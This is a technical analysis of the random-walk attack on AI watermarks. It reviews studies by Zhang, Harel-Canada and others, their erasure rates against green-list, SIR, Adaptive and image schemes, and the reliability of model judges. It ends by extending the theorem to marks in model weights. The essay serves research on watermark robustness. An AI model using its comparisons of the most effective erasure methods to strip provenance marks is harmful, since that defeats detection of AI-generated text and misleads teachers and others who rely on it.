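The Sandcastles judges date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 test that most resembles a step of the attack is in *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing model judges. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) planted faults in answers to open-ended questions and checked whether the judge lowered its score on a 1-to-10 scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its score for only 63% to 65% of the faulty answers. In the attack, the judge would wrongly approve the remaining third.

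DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected slightly more faults, between 65% and 69%. But harmless changes to the answer or the judge's instructions altered its verdict about 12% of the time, twice as often as for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one case, its average score for an answer fell from 9.5 to 2.0 when Hassell and colleagues only reordered the grading criteria.

Obvious damage is easier to catch. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two model judges checked small edits to existing texts. Texts garbled by swapping, repeating and dropping words passed both judges in at most 10% of cases. The judges also checked 529 edits meant to change a review's opinion of the food or the service. They rejected 84% of the edits that had failed, and human labels confirmed 94% of the edits the judges accepted. These two figures imply that the judges also rejected about half of the edits that had worked, and that much of their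 reliability came from strictness.

Fine judgements about style remain difficult for models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares human and model ratings of 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories. People rated the two groups much the same on most measures. The model judge gave every AI-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, fluency and four other qualities, although the stories came from five different models. On human-written stories, the rank correlation between its ratings and people's was at most 0.31, and only 0.01 for surprise.

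Other judges also favour AI-written text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but a model judge rated them at 310 on an Elo-style scale and GPT-5.2's drafts at 2,490. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that two stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, preferred model text to expert human writing in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

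This bias matters less for the attack because both the original and the edited text usually come from a model. The perfect scores are a more serious problem. A judge that gives both versions a 5 will approve the change even if the text has become slightly worse. Even fluency, which careless edits easily damage, can be hard to score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two open models with experts on 1,600 summaries and finds negative agreement on fluency.

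A model judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker gives it. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge with detailed criteria and a good reference text agreed with trained annotators on which of two texts was better in 88% to 92% of cases. Removing the criteria lowered agreement to between 72% and 78%, and removing the reference text lowered it even more. The attacker in the random walk already has a reference text, since the original answer is normally a good one.

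The type of judge also matters. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts that differed mainly in matters of taste. Models that only output a score, like the reward models in both attack papers, chose the text people preferred 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Models that reasoned in writing before deciding reached 81.8%, although results varied widely between genres. An attacker today could therefore probably do better than Zhang and colleagues did in 2023 by giving a reasoning model the original text and clear criteria. These experiments tested only single judgements, so it is uncertain whether such a judge would remain reliable over hundreds of edits.

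### Essays and code

Checking is far more dependable when a computer can run a test. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts names, and the attacker has 50 test cases. The tests have no position bias, and they are the same for the thousandth version of the program as for the first. Errors don't accumulate if the tests cover everything the attacker cares about. But if the tests miss some flaws, the walk can introduce them, just as it can introduce flaws that a judge misses. For example, a program may pass all 50 cases but crash on an empty list, or become unreadable.

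Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how useful tests are. They trained a small coding model on simulated conversations, which they selected partly by running a weaker and a stronger model's solutions against tests. When they replaced the tests with a model judge that compared each solution with the correct one, the trained model's average score on coding benchmarks dropped from 34.0 to 25.0. The model scored 21.0 without this training, so replacing the tests removed most of the improvement.

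Mathematics also has clear right answers, but asking a model to check them is not the same as running a test. In Hassell and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether answers to school maths problems were correct with 96% to 97% accuracy, compared with 54% to 62% on open-ended tasks. But when the researchers planted faults in maths answers the model had accepted, it changed its verdict only 41% to 55% of the time.

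## Where do the random changes come from, and why not just use another model?

A real attacker has to build the perturbation oracle P that the theorem assumes. The crudest P would replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues note that this works in principle but is slow when the vocabulary is large. If 10 of 50,000 tokens fit a given place, one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. Replacing six tokens at once would succeed about once in 10^22 attempts.

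Practical attacks therefore use a language model to propose words that fit the context. That model must not depend on the watermark's key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could refill a short span with a weak model and then resample the surrounding words with the original model. If the attacker only has access to the watermarked version of the original model, this resampling would put the watermark back into the text, and the walk's stationary distribution would depend on the key.

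In their text experiments, Zhang and colleagues used T5-XL, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, to replace a few words at a time. For images, they blanked out a small random square and had another image generator repaint it. If each square covers 2% of the picture, 100 accepted changes leave about 13% of it untouched, enough for anyone with a copy to recognise the original.

### From single words to whole documents

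Harel-Canada and colleagues used the same span refilling and six other kinds of change. Small gap-filling models replaced single words. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, paraphrased sentences and made two of the three kinds of change that rework large parts of the text. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, made the third.

| Change | Accepted | Seconds to make one change | Accepted words per second, with judging |
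|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a random word | 80% | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Replace a word where many others would fit | 82% | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Refill a span of six tokens | 67% | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase a sentence | 74% | 0.94 | 12.9 |
| Paraphrase several sections at once (DIPPER) | 36% | 213 | 0.4 |
| Rewrite the whole text | 42% | 29.6 | 1.9 |
| Paraphrase a sentence, then adjust the rest | 54% | 34.8 | 1.6 |

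The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages. It multiplies the words edited per step by the acceptance rate, then divides by the time for one change plus the 0.86 seconds that the judge, InternLM, took per verdict on the Sandcastles benchmark. It assumes that accepted and rejected changes are equally large.

An attacker who replaces one random word at a time spends almost nine times as long judging each replacement as making it. Sentence paraphrasing replaces far more words per second than any other method.

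### How large should a step be?

The number of calls to P is inversely proportional to the acceptance rate. A hundred accepted sentence paraphrases take about 135 attempts, or four minutes with judging. A hundred accepted DIPPER paraphrases take about 278 attempts and more than 16 hours. But each DIPPER paraphrase changes far more text, so the attacker needs fewer of them.

A simple model shows the trade-off between changing more places in a text at once and having the change accepted. Suppose a random replacement at any one place is acceptable 80% of the time, independently of the others. A change to m places at once then passes with probability 0.8^m, and the average number of places refreshed per attempt is m × 0.8^m. This average is 0.8 for one place, about 1.6 for four or five, and about 0.2 for twenty. It is highest when the judge accepts about 37% of attempts.

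By this rule, a sentence paraphrase should pass only about 2% of the time, because it edits 31 words on average, about 17 times as many as a single-word replacement. The actual rate was 74%, even higher than for refilling a short span. A model that rewrites a whole sentence can make the new words agree with one another, so acceptance depends on the model that proposes the change as well as on how large the change is.

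The three methods that use Llama-3.1-8B allow a fairer comparison. As the average edit grew from 31 to 105 to 138 words, acceptance fell from 74% to 54% to 42%. The larger changes still replaced more words per attempt, about 57 compared with 23. Large changes are therefore better than small ones by the theorem's measure of attack length, which is the number of calls to P. They lose this advantage when attack length is measured in seconds, because each large change takes about 30 times as long to make.

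These acceptance rates are averages, but the theorem requires a minimum rate that holds for every prompt and every text. For some prompts, the judge rejected every proposal from one of the whole-text methods. Even 100 rejections in a row don't prove that acceptance is impossible, since a true rate of 3% would produce such a run about 5% of the time. But at 3% or less, each accepted change would take at least 33 attempts on average. Acceptance was also somewhat lower for the more detailed prompts, though Harel-Canada and colleagues urge caution about this pattern because those prompts are also longer.

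Zhang and colleagues' program also undid the last accepted change if many proposals in a row failed, then continued from the earlier text. This can free a stuck walk, but the proof doesn't cover walks that undo changes this way.

### When a fresh answer is easier

The definition of P doesn't require the new text to resemble the old text. P could ignore the current text and have another model answer the prompt. A single accepted change would then mix the walk completely. It would also remove marks in the plot or the meaning, because the other model never receives the marked text.

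Suppose the other model has no watermark and its answers have the same distribution of quality as the marked model's. A fresh answer then has at least a 50% chance of being as good as the marked one or better. With nine fresh answers, the chance that the marked one beats them all is at most one in ten. The green-list detector has a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so the chance that it flags any of the nine is at most 0.03%.

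An attacker with an equally good unmarked model doesn't need the random walk. They can use that model directly, without any assumptions about connected graphs or mixing times, which is why some object that the theorem is trivial. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would be trivial if the perturbing model could write comparable text by itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise say that the attacker must be significantly weaker than the marked model.

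The walk gives a weaker attacker an advantage because they can check each small change separately. Suppose an answer has 30 independent sentences, and the attacker's model writes a good enough version of any one of them half the time. A whole answer written from scratch would be good enough only about once in a billion (2^30) attempts. By Ponde and colleagues' bound, a walk that rewrites one sentence at a time would come within 1% of its stationary distribution after about 480 attempts. The weak model can therefore reach a text it would practically never write from scratch, provided it starts from a good one and has a reliable judge.

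### Were the rewriting models weak enough?

Zhang and colleagues ran a control to show that T5-XL could not have written text as good as the watermarked text by itself. They gave it the opening of a news article and had it extend the text repeatedly until it was as long as the watermarked version, which Llama-2-7B had written. GPT-4 compared 40 such pairs in both orders and rated the watermarked text much better every time.

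All 40 attempts failed, but at the usual 95% confidence level the success rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, the attacker would need about 14 attempts on average, far fewer than the hundreds of steps in a walk. The true rate is probably far lower, because GPT-4 found the T5 texts much worse in every case.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality check was crucial to the attack's success. The control doesn't establish this, because T5 also had the advantage during the walk that most of the text around each gap came from Llama. Running the same walk without the quality check would have tested the claim directly.

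The control also leaves out GPT-3.5, which was the second quality check in most of the experiments and was more capable than Llama-2-7B. The walk used GPT-3.5 only to judge quality, so the experiment still shows what a weak rewriter can do with a good judge. But a real attacker with access to GPT-3.5 would have had little reason to run the walk, because GPT-3.5 could have written the article itself. For images, Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the watermarked models.

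It is less clear that the attacker was weak enough in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study. The watermarked model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the main rewriter was the 8B model from the same family. They report no control in which the smaller model answered the prompts alone.

The quality scores give some indirect evidence. InternLM's scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.45 for the 70B model's marked texts, depending on the watermark, 1.85 for GPT-4o's texts, and 0.05 for texts from the attack in which the 8B model rewrote everything. The 8B model's rewrites therefore scored much closer to the originals than the originals did to GPT-4o's texts. But the 8B model had a finished text to work from, so its rewrites may be better than anything it would write from the prompt alone. Still, the prompts asked only for short, ordinary texts, and a model of this size could plausibly produce an acceptable one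 within a few attempts.

If so, the study's low erasure rates are good evidence that random walks are difficult in practice, since the walks usually failed even with a stronger rewriter than the theorem assumes. But the rates are poor evidence that the watermark protects anything, because the attacker could have ignored the marked text and asked the 8B model to write a new one. A better test would mark the output of a much stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and give the attacker only the 8B rewriter.

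### Open-weight models in late 2026

When Zhang and colleagues published their theorem in November 2023, downloadable models had only just come close to the best closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Llama-2-70B, released that year, as the first open model to approach the frontier.

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight model on a combined index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

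Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. An open model may therefore be further behind on an attacker's unusual task than it is on public tests.

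For many tasks, such as writing a school essay or a plausible news article, an open model a few months behind the best one works just as well. A quality function that measures only how well the answer fits the prompt may rate both models' work equally. The attacker can then skip the walk and ask the open model for a new answer. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out a watermark that software adds during sampling, like the green-list bonus, but a watermark trained into the weights is harder to avoid.

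Asking another model for a fresh answer is also much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues imagine a student who spends a week and hundreds of dollars using GPT-4 as the judge for a single assignment. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a million tokens of that model's output cost $10 through its developer's online service. At that price, a 1,000-word essay costs between one and two cents, plus any reasoning the model does first. However, a hosted service may add its own watermark to the new essay.

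The random walk matters most for tasks at which the marked model is clearly better than other models. Suppose only the marked model can solve a math problem, and the wording of its proof carries a watermark. A weaker model may still be able to reword the proof one sentence at a time without changing the central idea. If every correct proof uses that idea, the key had no influence on it, so the attacker can keep the idea without keeping any of the watermark. If a few different ideas would work, the key could influence which one the model uses, but that choice could carry only a small part of a reliable mark, which needs at least 33,000 options.

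The walk is much slower when the marked model is better at the writing itself. Suppose the weaker model is rewriting a 30-sentence story, and only one in 1,000 of its replacement sentences is as good as the original. The walk would then need about 240,000 attempts, which would take five days at the speed of the sentence paraphraser and its judge. That may be acceptable for a single valuable text, but the judge would have to reject nearly all of the 999 worse sentences for every good one.

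## How well has the attack worked in experiments?

The two main tests of the random-walk attack on text seem to contradict each other, but much of the gap comes from how each group defined success. Zhang and colleagues weakened the watermarks of all three schemes they tried until the average text was hard to detect, with little loss of quality according to their judge. Harel-Canada and colleagues erased the watermark in only 26.1% of cases on average, or 10.5% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

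### Three schemes on short news texts

Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue news articles from their first 20 tokens, usually for another 200 tokens, under one of three watermarks. The first was the green-list scheme. The second, Unigram, uses a single green list for the whole text, so changing one word doesn't affect the colour of the next. The third, EXP, steers the choice of tokens with a key made of random numbers instead of a green list, and its detector measures how well a text lines up with that sequence of numbers.

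| Scheme | Average z-score, before → after | Average p-value, before → after | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 → 1.63 | 0.002 → 0.187 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 → 1.46 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ → 0.208 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 → 0.75 | under 0.0002 → 0.312 | −0.068 |

The p-value is the probability that a text written without the key would score at least as high. The green-list detector normally flags a text when its z-score exceeds 4, and the Unigram detector when it exceeds 6. The average attacked text scored well below both thresholds.

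These results are weaker than the theorem's guarantee. If the final texts were independent of the key, their z-scores would average roughly 0 and their p-values roughly 0.5. The attacked texts did not reach those averages with any of the three schemes, so some trace of the watermark probably remained.

In many runs, the program computed the detector's z-score for every intermediate text and stopped the attack early, once the score fell below 1.645. The average z-score of 1.63 for the green-list scheme therefore partly reflects this stopping rule, and Zhang and colleagues expect that longer runs would have weakened the watermarks further. An attacker can't use this rule if the detector is secret, because they can't compute the score.

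Zhang and colleagues also describe a rule for attackers who know nothing about the detector, which is to stop once a set share of the words has changed, such as 70% in a text of about 500 tokens. Their results table doesn't separate the runs that used each rule. The detector helps the attacker stop sooner, but a rough calculation suggests that the rule for stopping without it would usually be enough against the two green-list schemes. If the new words are green only as often as chance predicts, replacing 70% of the words leaves at most 30% of the surplus of green tokens. The average z-score would then fall from 6.24 to 1.9 or less for the green-list scheme, and from 8.21 to 2.5 or less for Unigram.

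### What the judge score leaves out

Zhang and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each attacked text with its original. They scored each comparison +1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the attacked text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. An average of −0.088 means that GPT-4 strongly preferred the original more often than the attacked text, by about nine percentage points. Slight preferences count as 0, so the score would be 0 even if GPT-4 had found every attacked text slightly worse.

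The scores are also averages over successful attacks only, and the results table does not give the share of attacks that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had already removed poor original texts, such as very repetitive ones, because the walk tends to preserve the repetition. They argue that better models won't produce such texts.

The researchers also tracked quality throughout the walk. The z-score fell steadily while the judge score fluctuated around 0, but this curve comes from only 12 texts. Each text was judged in two orders, so a single strong preference moves the average by 1/24, or about 0.04. Two such preferences would produce a loss as large as the one in the table, so the curve is too noisy to show whether quality declined by that much.

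One example is a news story about Hakeem Butler, an American football player on his way to a scouting event in Indianapolis. Fifteen accepted changes lowered its z-score from 7.34 to 2.78, and GPT-4 rated the text as equal to the original after 5, 10 and 15 changes. In the original, Butler comes from Iowa by bus. After ten changes he drives there "straight down the I-35 corridor", although that motorway doesn't go to Indianapolis. His remark that he is no benchwarmer later becomes "I always stand out". Llama had made up the original details too, so these changes would matter little to a propagandist who wants a plausible story. In another example, an essay was supposed to discuss the claim that beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions. The attacked version opens by misquoting this claim as "the beginner is king", which a teacher would probably mark down.

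Zhang and colleagues also tested the green-list scheme on longer texts. The z-score of the watermarked texts kept rising with length, but the score after the attack levelled off, so they conclude that the attack also works on long texts. This evidence is weak if the runs stopped at a fixed z-score, because the score after the attack would then be about the same at any length.

### Seven kinds of change against three schemes

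Harel-Canada and colleagues used longer texts, averaging about 650 words, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. They generated 90 texts with each of three watermarks and attacked the texts with the same seven kinds of change as in the lineage test. They used InternLM to judge each change and ran every walk for a fixed number of steps.

Besides the green-list scheme, the experiments covered SIR and Adaptive. SIR chooses its green list from the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact tokens, so that paraphrasing changes the list less. Adaptive also uses meaning, and after the opening of a text it marks only the places where many different words would fit.

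An attack succeeded if the final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If the scores of unmarked texts follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them exceed this threshold.

| Scheme | Average score, marked | Average score, unmarked | Standard deviation, unmarked | Gap in standard deviations | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 5.32 | −0.83 | 1.05 | 5.9 | 1.27 |
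| SIR | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 0.21 |
| Adaptive | 99.27 | 49.43 | 3.37 | 14.8 | 56.16 |

The published paper labels the two schemes inconsistently. Its table of starting scores gives 5.32 for the green-list scheme and 0.28 for SIR, as above, but its table of attack results reverses them. The preprint by Harel-Canada and colleagues labels the attack results the same way as the published version.

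The table of starting scores is almost certainly right. Its starting score of 5.32 is close to the 6.24 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the green-list scheme, and the corresponding standard deviation of 1.05 is about what a z-score should have. The detector with these scores also took only 0.15 seconds per text, which makes sense if it just counts tokens. The other took 5.78 seconds, which makes sense if it has to analyse meaning. The mix-up affects which scheme appears to have been the easiest to break.

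With the names corrected, the attacks erased the following percentages of marks, before and after human review.

| Change at each step | Green list | SIR | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a random word | 57.9 → 2.9 | 20.0 → 4.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Replace a word where many others would fit | 27.5 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Refill a span of six tokens | 37.4 → 9.4 | 32.4 → 22.7 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Paraphrase a sentence | 74.7 → 48.6 | 56.5 → 19.8 | 19.2 → 7.7 |
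| Paraphrase several sections at once (DIPPER) | 46.1 → 13.8 | 44.4 → 17.8 | 45.2 → 18.1 |
| Rewrite the whole text | 14.0 → 12.9 | 8.5 → 4.3 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Paraphrase a sentence, then adjust the rest | 49.1 → 29.4 | 7.8 → 3.1 | 4.7 → 2.9 |

The averages of 26.1% and 10.5% weight all 21 combinations equally, including several that never worked, but an attacker can choose the best one. After review, the best attack succeeded 48.6% of the time against the green-list scheme, 22.7% against SIR and 18.1% against Adaptive, an average of about 30%.

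The theorem's attacker doesn't know the watermarking scheme and so can't choose the best attack for each one. An attacker who always paraphrased sentences would have succeeded 25% of the time on average across the three schemes, still more than twice the published average.

These figures are imprecise because reviewers read at most 20 texts per combination. The 48.6% is the share of marks erased (74.7%) multiplied by the share of texts that reviewers found at least as good as the original (13 of 20). Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 32% to 61%, counting only the uncertainty from the small number of reviews.

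A student can discard a bad essay and try again, but can't check whether a secret detector would flag a good one. If an essay's quality is unrelated to whether its watermark was erased, sentence paraphrasing would remove the green-list watermark from about 75% of good essays, by the study's threshold.

### Strong marks and damaged text

Adaptive resisted best, but it started with by far the strongest signal, and its texts were worse. They averaged 16.2 grammar errors, compared with 3.7 for unmarked text from the same model. One had more than 250, mostly because of random capital letters inside words. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried many settings to balance detection and quality, and they kept the damaged texts because the scheme had produced them. Such texts raise the average, so the typical text probably had fewer errors, but part of Adaptive's resistance may have required lower text quality.

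The average text marked with SIR scored only 2.9 standard deviations above unmarked text. If the scores are normally distributed, a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 requires a threshold of about four standard deviations. At that threshold, the detector would miss the average SIR text even before an attack. SIR's low erasure rates are therefore weak evidence that it could protect text under a detector with so few false positives.

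### The lowest score and the final score

Harel-Canada and colleagues recorded the final and lowest detector scores for each walk. If the attacker could stop at the lowest score, the average erasure rate before review would rise from 26.1% to 36.4%.

The difference arises because a new word can be green by chance, so a detector's score fluctuates as it falls during the attack. In the text with 200 two-way choices, the expected z-score after 291 steps is 1.64, and individual walks typically differ from this by about 1. About half of the walks are below 1.645 at that point, and some of the rest were below it earlier but have risen again.

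An attacker who can run the detector can keep the text with the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues' theorem addresses a secret detector, where the attacker can't see when the score dips and continues past that point, so the final score is the right measure. In many of their runs, they instead stopped the attack based on the detector's score, which comes closer to measuring the lowest score.

The largest gap was for SIR with sentence paraphrasing, where 89.5% of walks went below the threshold at some point but only 56.5% ended there. The average SIR text started only about one standard deviation above the threshold, so small fluctuations could take it below. Adaptive texts started far above their threshold, and their two rates usually differed by only a few percentage points.

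Reviewers read only the final texts, so the study has no human-checked rate for attackers who stop at the lowest score. Those attackers' texts might also be better, because stopping earlier gives damage less time to accumulate.

### What the reviewers rejected

Ten volunteers, mostly with a background in science or engineering, compared successfully attacked texts with their originals without knowing which was which. They judged 172 of the 289 attacked texts, or 59.5%, to be worse.

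The damage to text quality depended mainly on the kind of change. For the green-list scheme, reviewers rejected 19 of 20 texts in which the attacker had replaced random words, but only one of 12 in which a model had rewritten the whole text at each step. Random word replacement raised the average number of grammar errors from 2.9 to 6.8 and tripled perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model. Whole-text rewriting preserved quality but rarely removed the watermark.

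Volunteers explained their choice in only 19 cases. Some complained that the text didn't follow the prompt. The heroine of one story was a waitress, although the prompt specified a barista, and a climate summit in a news article took place in the year 2113. Others complained about continuity, such as a character whose name changed from Emilie to Gil partway through. These errors lower quality even by Zhang and colleagues' measure.

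The judge's cut-off helps explain the damage. Harel-Canada and colleagues let InternLM accept texts that scored up to 0.46 below the original. Walks that replaced words or short spans lowered the average score by 0.39 to 0.50 over the whole attack, close to that limit, as one would expect if worse texts greatly outnumber better ones. Sentence paraphrasing lowered the score by only 0.13 to 0.21. A stricter cut-off might have saved more of the word-level texts, but the judge would have rejected more changes.

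The 59.5% probably overstates the damage, because the study has no control for ordinary differences in taste. If reviewers had compared two unattacked answers from the same model and rarely called a tie, they would have preferred the first about half the time. Comparing each original answer with a second unattacked answer to the same prompt would have shown how many rejections to expect from an attack that did no damage.

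Several comments also described both texts as bad. A poor original makes the attacker's task easier, since the attacked text only has to match its quality.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups attacked the green-list scheme by refilling short spans, and ended with almost the same average z-score. Zhang and colleagues reduced the score from 6.24 to 1.63. Harel-Canada and colleagues reduced it from 5.32 to 1.57, but counted only 37.4% of these attacks as successful, and only 9.4% after review.

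The low threshold explains much of this. The average of 1.57 is above the threshold of 1.27 used by Harel-Canada and colleagues but far below the usual detection threshold of 4. If the attacked texts' scores were roughly normally distributed with the published average and erasure rate, fewer than 1% would still exceed 4. Some of the original texts may also have scored below 4, since their average was only 5.32.

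A university that used a threshold of 1.27 would falsely accuse about 2.3% of honest students, which is far too many. Harel-Canada and colleagues' rates therefore understate how often the attack would keep a student from being caught under the green-list scheme. Their threshold is better suited to testing the theorem that the final text will be flagged no more often than text unrelated to the key. By that standard, about 97.7% of attacked texts should fall below the threshold, and none of the 21 combinations came close to that rate.

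The groups also measured quality differently. For the same scheme and kind of change, human reviewers found 15 of 20 attacked texts worse, while GPT-4's average score was only −0.088. These results are compatible. If three quarters of the texts were slightly worse and the rest were equal, the reviewers would judge 75% of them worse, but the GPT-4 score would be 0 because slight preferences don't count towards it. Zhang and colleagues' looser definition of an attack permits a small loss of quality, and neither study establishes how large the typical loss was.

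Access to the detector can also help an attacker, who can stop the walk as soon as the text falls below the detection threshold. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' span-refilling attacks on the green-list scheme, 60.7% of walks fell below the threshold at some point, but only 37.4% ended below it. Stopping in time would therefore have raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points before review.

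The texts also differed in length and quality. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 200 steps for a green-list text of about 150 words. Each step replaced a span of six words, so 200 steps could replace each word about eight times on average. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran 250 steps on texts more than four times as long, or about three replacements per word. The longer texts also came from a much better model, so a small rewriting model had more trouble matching their quality.

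The watermark in the second study was probably much weaker per token, perhaps because the larger model was more certain of its next word. Longer texts normally give a detector more evidence, but the difference in length doesn't explain the gap. If each token had been marked as strongly as in the first study, the longer texts would have started with a z-score of about 13 instead of 5.32.

The effect of the choice of judge is harder to estimate. Harel-Canada and colleagues relied on InternLM alone, without the second check for basic errors that Zhang and colleagues used. Neither study ran both judges on the same walks, so the judges' effect can't be separated from the effects of the texts and the rewriting models.

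The choice of schemes explains little of the low average success rate after review in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study. Excluding Adaptive would raise it only from 10.5% to 13.5%.

### Images

Zhang and colleagues also attacked two image watermarks. Stable Signature builds its mark into the part of the generator that produces the final picture. Invisible Watermark, the default for the Stable Diffusion models, hides its mark in the frequency components of a finished image. They generated 200 images and dropped those whose mark was too weak to detect before the attack, which left 141 for Invisible Watermark and all 200 for Stable Signature. Each walk consisted of 100 accepted repaintings of small squares of the image.

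The attack raised the average p-value from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 0.00002 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark. The judge scores were −0.088 and −0.138, respectively. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell only slightly, from 35.64 to 35.51.

An average p-value can hide large differences between images. Unmarked images have p-values that average 0.5. If 12% of the Stable Signature images had lost their mark completely and the rest had kept it intact, the average would be about 0.06, almost exactly the published figure. The result shows that the attack weakened at least some of the marks, but not that most images escaped detection.

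In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) tested an attack based on the random walk that needs much less computation. They marked 200 photographs with two recent neural-network schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, and with Broken-Arrows, a 2008 scheme that uses no neural network. The detectors had a false positive rate of one in a million.

Their attack repeatedly compresses and reconstructs the picture with a neural network, which tends to discard fine details, including parts of the watermark. It stops when the picture differs from the marked original by a set amount. To match that amount precisely, the attack goes back to the previous round's picture and replaces patches of it with patches from the final round's picture until the difference reaches the set amount.

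Gesny and Giboulot measure the difference by PSNR, which is based on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. A higher PSNR means two pictures are more alike. Gesny and Giboulot added the watermarks at a PSNR of 42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 2 per pixel on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. At 35 decibels the difference is about 4.5, and at 30 it is about 8.

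The plots show success rate against PSNR (higher values mean less distortion) instead of a single erasure rate, and they combine this attack with another that uses a neural network to guide the changes. Under these two attacks, Broken-Arrows was the most secure scheme when PSNR was at least 35 decibels, while Videoseal held up better when the attacker could distort the picture further. The compression attack was particularly effective against Broken-Arrows because it removes the medium-sized details in which that scheme hides much of its mark.

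The quality function in Zhang and colleagues' theorem measures how well a picture fits the prompt, whereas PSNR measures how closely it matches one particular picture. If the prompt is for a beach at sunset, a picture of a different beach may fit equally well, but its PSNR would be very low. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by a few pixels can also lower its PSNR sharply, although few viewers would notice. Conversely, a slight blur may leave PSNR high even if people find the picture worse.

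A limit on PSNR also keeps the attack close to its starting point, so the attack can't mix. Unlike the random walk, it never rejects a bad change and tries another, but continues until it reaches the limit. The experiment therefore tests whether a watermark survives limited distortion, which is the standard for a weak watermark, and its result isn't evidence for or against the theorem about strong ones.

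Gesny and Giboulot say their version worked far better than the original design, with a fraction of the computation. For images, Zhang and colleagues' original attack used a reward model during the walk and GPT-4 only to assess the results. Gesny and Giboulot describe it as relying on GPT to judge quality during the attack, which somewhat overstates the computation it needed.

Attackers who can query or inspect the detector can erase a watermark with far smaller changes than attackers who can't. With full access to the Videoseal and TrustMark detectors, Gesny and Giboulot erased the marks at a PSNR of nearly 60 decibels, a typical difference of about a quarter of one brightness level. Broken-Arrows was harder to erase. Even with the secret key, the best possible attack needed about ten times that difference to succeed on every image. Attackers who could neither inspect nor query the detector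 had to make changes large enough to lower PSNR to 30 decibels or less to erase any of the three marks.

Other removal methods are simpler. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, added a second watermark over the first and tested 96 combinations of schemes and image collections. The most effective second watermark reduced detection of Stable Signature to nearly zero at a false positive rate of 1%, without a quality judge or a long series of repaintings. For two of the eight schemes, however, no second watermark reduced detection below 50%. Zhang and colleagues say the advantage of their attack is its generality, not its efficiency.

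## Does the theorem apply to a mark in a model's weights?

Zhang and colleagues mention watermarks in model weights in only one sentence, as a separate line of work on protecting intellectual property. But their proof doesn't depend on the marked object being a text or an image. It also applies to a network's weights if the same assumptions hold, though they may not hold for a real network.

Nobody seems to have published this extension, and other researchers have not checked the derivation below. The closest work is *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), which cites the impossibility theorem as a reason to assume the attacker has limited knowledge. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies whether a thief can remove the watermark from a stolen network, but uses complexity theory rather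 than random walks.

### Replacing the text with a network

| In the theorem | For a weight mark |
|---|---|
| Prompt x | The task and the network's architecture |
| Response y | One complete setting of the weights, w |
| Quality Q(x, y) | The network's score, from 0 to 1, on a fixed benchmark |
| Perturbation oracle P | Small random changes to the weights, or a short training run |
| High-quality graph | All settings that score at least q, linked by the changes P can make |

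A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the weights have a finite number of possible settings. The theorem's formal definitions also fit weights. Zhang and colleagues define a generative model as any efficient randomised procedure that takes a prompt and returns an output. A training procedure that takes a task and returns a network meets this definition.

The restated theorem needs three assumptions:

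1. For every fixed setting w, the detector flags w with probability at most ε_pos over the random choice of key.
2. From any setting, P returns one that scores at least as well with probability at least ε_pert.
3. The high-quality graph is irreducible and aperiodic.

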